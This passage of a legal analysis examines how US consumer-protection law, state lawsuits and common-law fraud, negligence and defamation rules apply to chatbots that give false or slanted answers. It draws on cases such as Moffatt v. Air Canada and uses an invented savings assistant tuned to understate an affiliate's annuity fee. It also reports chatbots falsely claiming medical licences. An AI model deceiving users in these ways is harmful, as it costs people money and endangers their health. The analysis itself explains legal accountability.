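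For the savings assistant, a sentence in the terms of service would clearly not be adequate disclosure. A permanent notice above the chat window saying "This assistant promotes annuities sold by our affiliate" might cover a slanted recommendation, but it would not cover the false fee. A user who knows about a sales motive expects enthusiasm but still assumes that the numbers are right. To correct that assumption, the company would have to announce that its fee figures are too low, which would defeat the purpose of falsifying them. Similarly, a notice on the medicines assistant would protect the user only if it named the drug and the error.

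Disclosure is therefore a realistic option for a company whose chatbot's answers show a preference, but it is of little use if the answers are false.

### Commercial aims and the companies covered

Neither the phrase "unexpected objectives" nor the FTC's reasoning is limited to ideological aims. Savers would not expect a chatbot to understate the fee on an affiliate's annuity in order to sell it. But the examples that commenters quote from the draft concern ideology or compliance with state law, so applying it to commercial steering is an inference from the general wording. That inference seems safe because the FTC has long treated disguised advertising as deceptive.

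The draft would add little to a case about the false fee, because a false express claim about cost is already deceptive. It would matter more if the assistant quoted every fee correctly but always steered users towards the annuity, much as the models tested by Wu and colleagues steered users towards sponsored flights.

The FTC takes no position on whether hidden steering is also "unfair", the other kind of conduct that Section 5 bans. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Sayyed doubts that receiving answers a user finds politically disagreeable would count as substantial injury. A loss of $40,000 would more clearly qualify, and Sayyed accepts that rival products do not make an injury avoidable if the practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. Unfairness could therefore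 be a useful second argument in the case of the savings assistant.

The FTC's official summary refers to companies that "market" AI systems, which covers the deployer of the savings assistant even if that company did not train the underlying model. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, the FTC has also taken the position that companies' consumer-protection liability extends to what their autonomous AI agents do. The FTC is therefore unlikely to excuse a deployer because a chatbot, rather than an employee, misquoted the fee.

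The draft's theory of a broken promise is harder to apply to fine-tuners. One that publishes a doctored model and advertises it as accurate has made a representation to everyone who downloads it. But a contractor that works only for the financial company has told savers nothing, so the theory does not fit it well.

A base-model provider that knew nothing about the steering seems to face even less legal risk. When the FTC acted against the writing service Rytr in 2024, Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, dissented. He argued that penalising the developer of a multipurpose tool because others could use it deceptively stretched the agency's authority. His argument concerned unfairness, but the same reluctance would probably protect a provider whose model someone else had altered.

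### Whether the companies made the promise

Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, argues that the agency has assumed that AI companies made the promise on which its case depends. The draft uses slogans from different companies to attribute one promise to the whole industry, and it lacks the consumer evidence that the FTC normally needs when an implied claim is unclear. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that xAI advertised Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". These are different promises, and customers can choose between them.

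The figure on fact-checking may show that people rely on AI answers, but it does not show what they believe about the system's aims. A person can rely on a chatbot while expecting it to weigh accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers tell the public and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the draft to the FTC's 1978 proposal to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

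The FTC can partly answer this objection. Its 1983 policy allows it to presume what consumers believe in some cases of omission, as Sayyed acknowledges, and it hardly needs a survey to show that savers expect a quoted fee to be the real one. In a case against a single company, the agency could also use the company's own statements, such as a claim that its assistant is independent. The objection is therefore strong against an industry-wide theory but much weaker in a case against the deployer of the savings assistant.

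Sayyed also objects to how the draft treats materiality. The FTC's policy calls for "special caution" before treating some implied claims as material. Sayyed thinks that caution matters most when the distortion affects "only a subset of outputs on contested topics". If a chatbot slants its answers about one historical controversy, many users might never ask about it, or might not care.

But a small subset of answers can matter a lot. Answers about the annuity's fee may be a tiny share of those the savings assistant gives, yet one of them costs the user $40,000. Sayyed himself accepts that the FTC can presume materiality for claims about performance, health or safety, and that presumption would cover the medicines assistant.

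### What "accurate" means

Developers can test a program that reads medical scans against confirmed diagnoses, but they have no equivalent test for everything a language model might write. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the idea of such a test to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is "accurate". They add that developers have to teach a newly trained model how to hold a conversation, often by collecting human judgements about which answers are better. There is no neutral version of the model for the FTC to restore. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise says that the draft misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

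Zweifel-Keegan asks what standard would define an accurate model. It might be one that faithfully reflects its training data, even if the data are skewed, or one whose training data reflect the world. For advice, there may be no standard. Sayyed gives the example of someone asking about their marriage, to whom several well-designed systems could give different but equally defensible answers. OpenAI reworked its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes this as a subjective editorial decision, since tone affects how people understand even factual information.

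Sayyed proposes to meet this objection by limiting the policy to things that can be checked, which might include whether a system obeyed a constraint its maker had announced or consulted the sources it was supposed to consult. An annuity's yearly charge and a documented drug interaction would easily qualify, but advice such as "This annuity would suit you" would not. If the savings assistant gave that advice because its designers wanted to sell annuities, the FTC would do better to challenge the undisclosed sales aim than to argue that the advice was inaccurate.

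### Political direction and free speech

The draft's examples, which include "equity", "historical injustices" and efforts to avoid discrimination, share a political leaning. Sayyed argues that the test for deception cannot depend on the ideology behind a design choice, and that the FTC should either apply the same rule to all undisclosed aims or show that consumers view some of them differently.

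The FTC could have taken examples from the other direction from Grok. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF list several times xAI's chatbot departed from what users would expect, including its unprompted remarks about South Africa, and say that the FTC never investigated. They contrast this with the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which the president has called a "radical left, woke company". Grok's earlier instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation would also have illustrated the theory well.

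Some critics reject the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Removing that preference would presumably have improved the recommendations. The National Consumer Law Center makes a similar argument in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* and urges the FTC to abandon the draft. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also wants it withdrawn.

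The one-sidedness also creates a constitutional problem. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from restricting speech because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that the government may not try to correct what it sees as bias in private expression. The ACLU argues that using deception law against companies' "ideological objectives" is what the Court ruled out. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers implicitly promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent warning.

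The disclosure option raises a separate objection, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The three groups argue that the FTC is instead asking companies to confess that they have put ideology ahead of accuracy. The agency does not specify how prominent the disclosure must be, and it concedes in another footnote that the line defining bias "may be difficult to draw".

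Both constitutional objections are much weaker when the aim is commercial. "Our affiliate sells this annuity" is an undisputed factual statement. False statements made to sell a product also have far less protection than political opinions. Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that fraud is still one of the traditional exceptions to the strictest First Amendment review. Even the three groups accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injuries. It is still unsettled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech at all.

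The groups also suggest factual disclosures that might survive a court challenge, such as publishing a commercial chatbot's system prompt. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publishing the prompt would reveal an operator's written instruction to understate a fee, but not a false fee the chatbot had learned through fine-tuning, because the prompt need not mention it.

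### Support for the draft and its current status

The published comments are largely critical, but some commenters support the underlying idea. Sayyed agrees that secretly designing a system to do something other than what its maker claims can deceive consumers. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, asks the FTC to go further and cover undisclosed reliance on sources controlled by foreign states. That extension would apply to a chatbot that misleads users because of the sources it draws on, even if its operator did not choose the slant.

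The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the document as a proposal on August 19. The FTC does not appear to have adopted, revised or withdrawn it by early December 2026.

Adopting the draft policy statement would not change the law. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case, and since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Ignoring a policy statement does not expose a company to the civil penalties for breaking a rule. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF still expect the draft to influence companies, because an investigation is expensive even when the legal theory behind it is weak.

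### Whether Section 5 displaces state AI laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. The FTC claims that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, and it names Colorado as an example.

Colorado's original Artificial Intelligence Act aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions. In May 2026, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. It requires developers to document their systems and businesses to notify the people affected. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new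 AI bias law* (2026). The FTC says the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because a company might secretly sacrifice accuracy to avoid liability for discrimination.

Sayyed finds a flaw in this argument within the draft itself. If adequate disclosure prevents deception, a company can comply with both Colorado law and Section 5 by adjusting its system to meet the state's requirements and telling users that it has done so. The ACLU adds that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey anti-discrimination law, so compliance would not deceive them even without disclosure.

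It is also unclear whether the FTC has the authority to preempt state AI laws with a policy statement. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite the Federal Communications Commission's attempt in 2008 to enforce the principles of its 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The executive order also calls for legislation to preempt state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if the FTC could do so with a policy statement.

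Sayyed says that an agency seeking binding, nationwide effect must go through its formal rulemaking procedure. But the three groups argue that even a formal rule would fail, because Congress never gave the FTC power to set national standards for AI outputs.

The FTC's more modest claim, that obeying one law does not excuse a company from another, is well supported. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) reports that the FTC took this position in October 2026, when it warned 24 health care companies that following another federal agency's price-disclosure rules would not protect them if their pricing misled patients. Likewise, the financial company could not defend a false fee by showing that its assistant complied with state AI law. But the FTC's preemption theory concerns state laws that force companies to alter AI outputs. It gives no reason to doubt ordinary state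 bans on deceptive business practices, which prohibit much the same conduct as Section 5.

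## State consumer-protection suits over chatbots

Every US state has its own law against deceptive business practices. Many of these laws use the wording of Section 5, and Florida's requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret that section. The savings assistant's false fee should therefore be deceptive under state law for mostly the same reasons as under federal law.

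### How state statutes differ from Section 5

The first difference is that a state attorney general can usually seek civil penalties for a first violation, which the FTC cannot do under Section 5 alone. The maximum penalty varies widely. It is $2,000 for each willful violation in the Kentucky suit described below and $10,000 in Florida.

Consumers can also sue on their own behalf in most situations. The user who lost $40,000 on the annuity has no claim under Section 5 but might have one under state law. Florida lets consumers recover their actual damages and legal fees. Texas allows up to three times the economic loss if the company acted knowingly. Some states bar class actions under these statutes, which makes small losses hardly worth suing over.

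State laws differ on whether a company must have known that its statement was false. Colorado's statute covers many kinds of false statement only if the business made them knowingly or recklessly. In *Gregg v. Ameriprise Financial* (2021), a couple accused a financial adviser of misleading them about life insurance, and Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a business can violate the state's general ban on deceptive conduct without knowing that its statement is false. Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require knowledge either.

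States also differ on whether a consumer must prove reliance, meaning that the consumer acted because of the false statement. Pennsylvania and Texas generally require it when a consumer sues over a misrepresentation. Florida requires only that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The user who bought the annuity after asking about its cost could probably show reliance. Someone who asked about the fee and was given the false figure, but would have bought the annuity anyway, would have more difficulty showing it.

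### Suits over advertising and design

Texas brought an early case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

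The case settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed that for five years it would either explain how it calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor check it. Although the alleged deception was entirely in the advertising, this remedy could also help against selective deception. If the financial company had to explain how it measured its assistant's accuracy, customers and regulators could see whether it had tested the assistant on questions about the annuity.

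Kentucky was the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at O'Melveny. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana. The company runs Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) lists five counts: deceptive practices, unfair use of children's data, a claim under the state's data-protection act, violations of other state statutes and the state constitution, and unjust enrichment.

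Kentucky alleges deception in both the advertising and the design of Character.AI. It says the company presented the service as safe for young people and did not disclose that its chatbots could tell children that the chatbots were real. It also objects to characters labelled "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors". Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that the state wants an order covering how the company creates, designs and promotes Character.AI. Such an order could go further than the FTC's settlement with Workado, which did not require changes to the detector itself.

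Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and no ruling has been reported in the Kentucky case. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court for child-safety and privacy protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from pursuing a consumer-protection case, but the state has to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors, so a large penalty against a small deployer may never be paid in full.

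Florida's case against OpenAI is much broader. The state sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Florida's complaint has ten counts:

- four under the state's deceptive-practices statute, covering unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct and the collection of children's data
- negligence and gross negligence
- two product-liability counts, for defective design and failure to warn
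- fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI alone
- public nuisance, meaning harm to the public as a whole.

The deception count mainly concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. Florida alleges that the company falsely presented it as safe, adequately tested and able to carry out complex tasks. The complaint describes advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or encourage people to use it for health care, and alleges that they do not disclose that it can be wrong. It also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Sayyed regards a very similar slogan as puffery, so OpenAI has an obvious defense on that point, but its claims about safety testing are easier to check.

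Florida cites an international study as evidence of unreliability. The study found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. A test that broad would probably miss the savings assistant's false fee.

The same count alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language falsely suggest that it has human characteristics. The alleged deception is in the chatbot's design, although users encounter it through the chatbot's words. Florida is also trying to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly directed the conduct. If that theory succeeds, an executive who ordered the savings assistant's false fee could also face personal liability.

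Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its suit against OpenAI. The case still went to federal court for a time before a judge sent it back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December.

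On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company misled consumers about safety and designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and keep talking. The alleged deception is again in the advertising and design, and the states cite the chatbot's statements, including dangerous medical advice, mainly to show that the product was less safe than OpenAI said.

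The suits are separate, so the counts and statutes differ. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska, for example, relies on two general consumer-protection statutes and a law on the design of online services for children. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman over similar safety claims, Bot Mutiny reports.

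These cases are at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true. The states accuse the companies of overselling products that are unsafe or unreliable in general, rather than of deceiving users on selected subjects.

### A chatbot that claimed a medical licence

Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies comes closer, because the falsehood was in the chatbot's own answer. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, sets out the conversation.

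A state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether the assessment could show if medication would help, the chatbot replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

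Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act rather than its deceptive-practices statute. The Act bans practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence, and the state can seek an injunction under it without showing that anyone was injured. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, but Pennsylvania argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to present itself as a licensed doctor.

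The problem extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how, in June, a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA obtained false Pennsylvania licence numbers from chatbots on five other sites. On some of them, he had to write the doctor's personality himself. This suggests that a chatbot playing a doctor will often invent credentials when asked for them, even if nobody trained it to lie about licences.

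A licensing law would help against the medicines assistant if it claimed to be a pharmacist or a doctor. If it made no such claim, a state would have to argue that answering questions about drug interactions is the practice of medicine. That argument would also apply to the assistant's correct answers, because licensing laws control who may give medical advice, whether or not it is accurate. A state that objected only to the false answer would do better to use its deceptive-practices statute.

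### Missouri's inquiry into answers about Donald Trump

One state, Missouri, has tried to use a deceptive-practices statute against chatbot answers on a single subject. In July 2025, its attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a report that several chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to rate the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might violate the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which bans deception in the sale or advertising of goods and services. He asked the companies for internal records about whether they had suppressed information to produce a "deliberately curated response".

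His theory resembles the one the FTC proposed a year later in its draft on undisclosed steering. Critics objected that a ranking of presidents is an opinion, with no correct order. The Verge reported that Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had apparently declined to produce a ranking, and that the request for records was broad enough to cover almost everything about how a company trains its models. Many critics thought the letters were an attempt to pressure companies into giving more flattering answers about the president. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

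These objections are weak against an inquiry into the savings assistant, because an attorney general can check the annuity's fee. The Missouri letters also illustrate a practical advantage of state enforcement, which is that an attorney general can request a company's internal records after seeing a few suspicious answers, before proving that anyone chose to mislead users.

### Laws that rule out blaming the AI

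A deployer might argue that the chatbot, not the deployer, made the false statement. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy-rights group EPIC, makes the general point that no law has an exemption for AI. Utah and California have written rules specifically against this defence.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024. Under it, a business accused of violating a law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement", carried out the violative act or was used to further the violation. The legislature amended the law in 2025, keeping this rule and extending the act to July 2027.

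The rule leaves other defences in place. Utah's main consumer statute lists many deceptive acts that a business commits only if it acts "knowingly or intentionally". The financial company could not blame the assistant for misquoting the fee, but it could still say that it did not know about the false figure. A state relying on one of those listed acts would have to prove otherwise.

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Under it, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The three verbs fit the base-model provider, the fine-tuner and the deployer respectively. It is less clear whether they include a host that only stores a model's files.

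AB 316 does not make any of these parties automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If a stranger had secretly trained the savings assistant's model to understate the fee, the deployer could still blame the stranger. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits a lawsuit by the user who lost $40,000 better than a state's action for penalties, because a state can seek penalties without having suffered the loss itself.

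### What 1,000 false answers could cost in Florida

Suppose 1,000 people in Florida ask the savings assistant about the annuity and receive the false fee. Florida's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" its conduct was deceptive, so the penalty might apply to a company that had never checked its assistant's answers about its affiliate's fees.

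The statute does not define a single violation, and the total depends almost entirely on how a court counts.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Offering an assistant that understates the fee | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each sale of the annuity, if 50 users bought it | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each user who received the false fee | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Each false answer, if every user received three | 3,000 | $30 million |

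Counting violations by user seems the most natural approach. California's supreme court did the equivalent in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, counting one violation per customer regardless of how many false statements the salesperson made to them. The decision does not bind courts in Florida.

Counting communications as violations can produce very large penalties. In a later case, *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. But it struck out the penalties for sales conversations because there was no evidence of what the sales staff had said. Chatbot operators often keep transcripts, so a state suing over the savings assistant might have evidence of what the assistant told users.

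Florida raises the maximum penalty to $15,000 when a willful violation victimises someone aged 60 or over, and an assistant for retirement savers is likely to have many such users. If 600 of the 1,000 users were in that group, the maximum, counting one violation per user, would rise from $10 million to $13 million. In Kentucky, $2,000 for each of 1,000 users would come to $2 million.

These figures are maximums, and a judge can impose much less. Florida's statute also exempts banks and activities regulated under the state's insurance laws. Because annuities are usually insurance products, the company would probably argue that the insurance exemption covers its assistant's answers about them. If a court agreed, the company would owe no penalty under this statute, and the case would pass to insurance regulators.

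## Claims by people who were misled or falsely described

Even if an insurance exemption blocks a state's case, the user who lost $40,000 can still sue the financial company under the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. The two claims that fit a false answer are negligent misrepresentation and fraud. A person or business that a chatbot describes falsely may instead have a defamation claim.

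### Negligent misrepresentation and fraud

The details vary by state, but many US courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the judges, professors and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. Under its rule on negligent misrepresentation, a business that supplies false information to guide other people's transactions, without taking reasonable care to get it right, must pay for the financial loss they suffer by justifiably relying on it. Fraud requires a more blameworthy state of mind than negligence.

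| What the user must show | Negligent misrepresentation | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Yes | Yes, about something material |
| The company's state of mind | It did not take reasonable care | It knew the statement was false, or was reckless about the truth, and meant users to act on it |
| Reliance | Justifiable, and the user's own carelessness can count against her | Justifiable, but she need not investigate |
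| Usual measure of loss | What she is out of pocket | In many states, the value of the bargain she was promised |

The savings assistant gave a specific false fee to someone deciding whether to buy, so the first row is easy to show. Carelessness should not be hard to show either. A company that invites savers to ask about fees but never checks what its assistant tells them about its own affiliate's product has failed to run an obvious test.

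A negligent misrepresentation claim can still fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. New York requires a special relationship between the parties, closer than that of an ordinary buyer and seller. Some states restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss when a contract governs the deal.

The amount a user can recover may also depend on the type of claim. Suppose the user paid $400,000 for an annuity that is worth $360,000 with its true fee and would have been worth $410,000 with the fee she was quoted. She would usually recover $40,000 for negligent misrepresentation, but in many states she could recover $50,000 for fraud. In a fraud case, a court can also add punitive damages to punish the defendant.

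The Restatement has a separate rule for false information given carelessly that leads to physical injury. This rule fits the medicines assistant better because it does not require a business transaction.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false answer to a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not give the discount after travel.

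Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of CA$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site.

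The tribunal then applied the Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation, which resembles the American one. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is less trustworthy than another. Without the false answer, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the answer caused the loss.

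Moffatt had claimed $880. The tribunal worked out what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges, and awarded the difference of $650.88. With interest and fees, the total came to $812.02.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, calls the decision an incremental development, since earlier cases had concerned automated tools with pre-programmed responses. In an email exchange among law scholars reproduced in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), Steve Hedley described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision doesn't bind any US court. But its central point is that a company is responsible for what it publishes through its own chatbot. That needs no new legal theory, and a US court would probably agree with it. Moffatt won without showing why the chatbot was wrong, and the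 savings user could do the same in a negligence claim.

### A chatbot's promise in China

By contrast, a Chinese ruling reported in January 2026 went against the user. The user had asked a chatbot about a university's campuses and received wrong information. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

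The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise of its own. It also found that the company had not authorised the chatbot to make promises on its behalf or shown any intention to be bound by them. The court applied ordinary fault rules to the wrong information and found that the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

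Neither decision treats the chatbot as someone who can be responsible, so in *Moffatt* the company had to answer for what the chatbot said, and in the Hangzhou case nobody had made the promise. The results are compatible because misrepresentation does not require a promise. A customer can lose money by believing false information even if the company never agreed to be bound by it.

The savings user might still argue that the quoted fee is part of her contract. US law is more favorable to that argument than the Hangzhou ruling, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract even when no employee knows of it. But she would have to overcome the written annuity contract, which states a different fee.

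### Whose knowledge counts

Deliberately making a chatbot mislead users about selected subjects can satisfy the intent requirement for fraud. A model that makes random errors should sometimes overstate the annuity's fee and make similar errors about competitors' fees. If the savings assistant is right about every other product but always understates this annuity's fee, the most likely explanation is that someone made it do so. A later section covers how a plaintiff could prove this.

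The court would then ask who knew the fee was false. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to their company, so if a manager ordered the false fee as part of her job, the company would normally be liable for fraud. Liability is less clear if one employee knows that the annuity costs 3% a year and another knows that the assistant quotes 1%, but neither knows both. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities-fraud case, a federal appeals court refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way. It looked instead for an individual who was responsible for the statement and had the guilty state of mind.

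If a contractor did the fine-tuning, the contractor's knowledge counts as the company's only if the contractor was acting as the company's agent. A stranger who altered a public model before the company downloaded it is not an agent. The company might be negligent for failing to test the model, but it would not have committed fraud. The stranger might have committed fraud, because fraud can cover someone who plants a false statement expecting another party to pass it on.

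Singapore's highest court considered a similar question about software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the other side argued that the sale was a mistake the program's owner must have known about. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. Unlike a chatbot, that program always gave the same output for the same input. But the approach would still make sense for a chatbot trained to quote one particular false fee, because whoever trained it knows what it will tell users.

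A company can also acquire the knowledge required for fraud later. If customers complain about the fee and the company leaves the assistant running unchanged, it can no longer claim that it believed the answer. Recklessness is enough for fraud, and it includes stating a figure as fact while knowing there is no basis for it.

### Reliance, disclaimers and terms of service

The annuity contract is probably the user's biggest problem. Under the Restatement, a fraud victim does not have to investigate a statement unless it is obviously false, but many courts hold that nobody can justifiably rely on a statement that a written contract directly contradicts. The Texas supreme court took this approach in *JPMorgan Chase v. Orca Assets* (2018), against an experienced oil and gas company. Pennsylvania's supreme court was more forgiving in *Toy v. Metropolitan Life* (2007), where it let a consumer pursue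 her claim that an agent had sold her life insurance as a savings plan, although the policy would have shown her the truth. The Pennsylvania approach would be much better for the savings user, especially if the fee was buried in a long document.

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" may also weaken her claim, but it should not defeat it because, as under Section 5, such a notice does not prepare users for a consistent error. The company would also have difficulty arguing that customers should have ignored the chatbot's answers when it invited them to ask the questions. No US court appears to have decided whether such a notice defeats reliance on a chatbot's statements about its operator's own product.

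Terms of service can limit what the user recovers even if she proves her case. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the defence failed. Low asked whether the terms would have been enforceable against a consumer in Canada, which the tribunal did not have to decide.

In the United States, businesses can often limit their liability for negligence but not for fraud. California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule also bars clauses that limit damages for willful injury. If the savings assistant's terms capped liability at $100, a user in California who proved only negligence might recover $100, while one who proved fraud could recover her whole loss.

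Arbitration clauses are harder to escape. They send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and they often bar customers from bringing a joint claim. Since *Prima Paint* (1967), the arbitrator generally decides whether fraud induced the whole contract, unless the alleged fraud concerned the arbitration clause itself. A user's best argument is that she never agreed to the clause. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that a website had linked to in small, inconspicuous print. A company that lets anyone use its assistant on a public page, without creating an account, may not have obtained users' agreement to any terms.

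### Walters v. OpenAI

Someone a chatbot describes falsely may never have used it or accepted its terms. Defamation law protects people and businesses against false statements of fact that damage their reputations. The statement must reach someone other than its subject, and the speaker must be at fault. In most states, a private person must show at least negligence. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

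The false answers in the two invented cases concern an annuity and a drug, so neither case involves defamation. Defamation would arise if the financial company trained its assistant to tell users falsely that a rival was under investigation for fraud.

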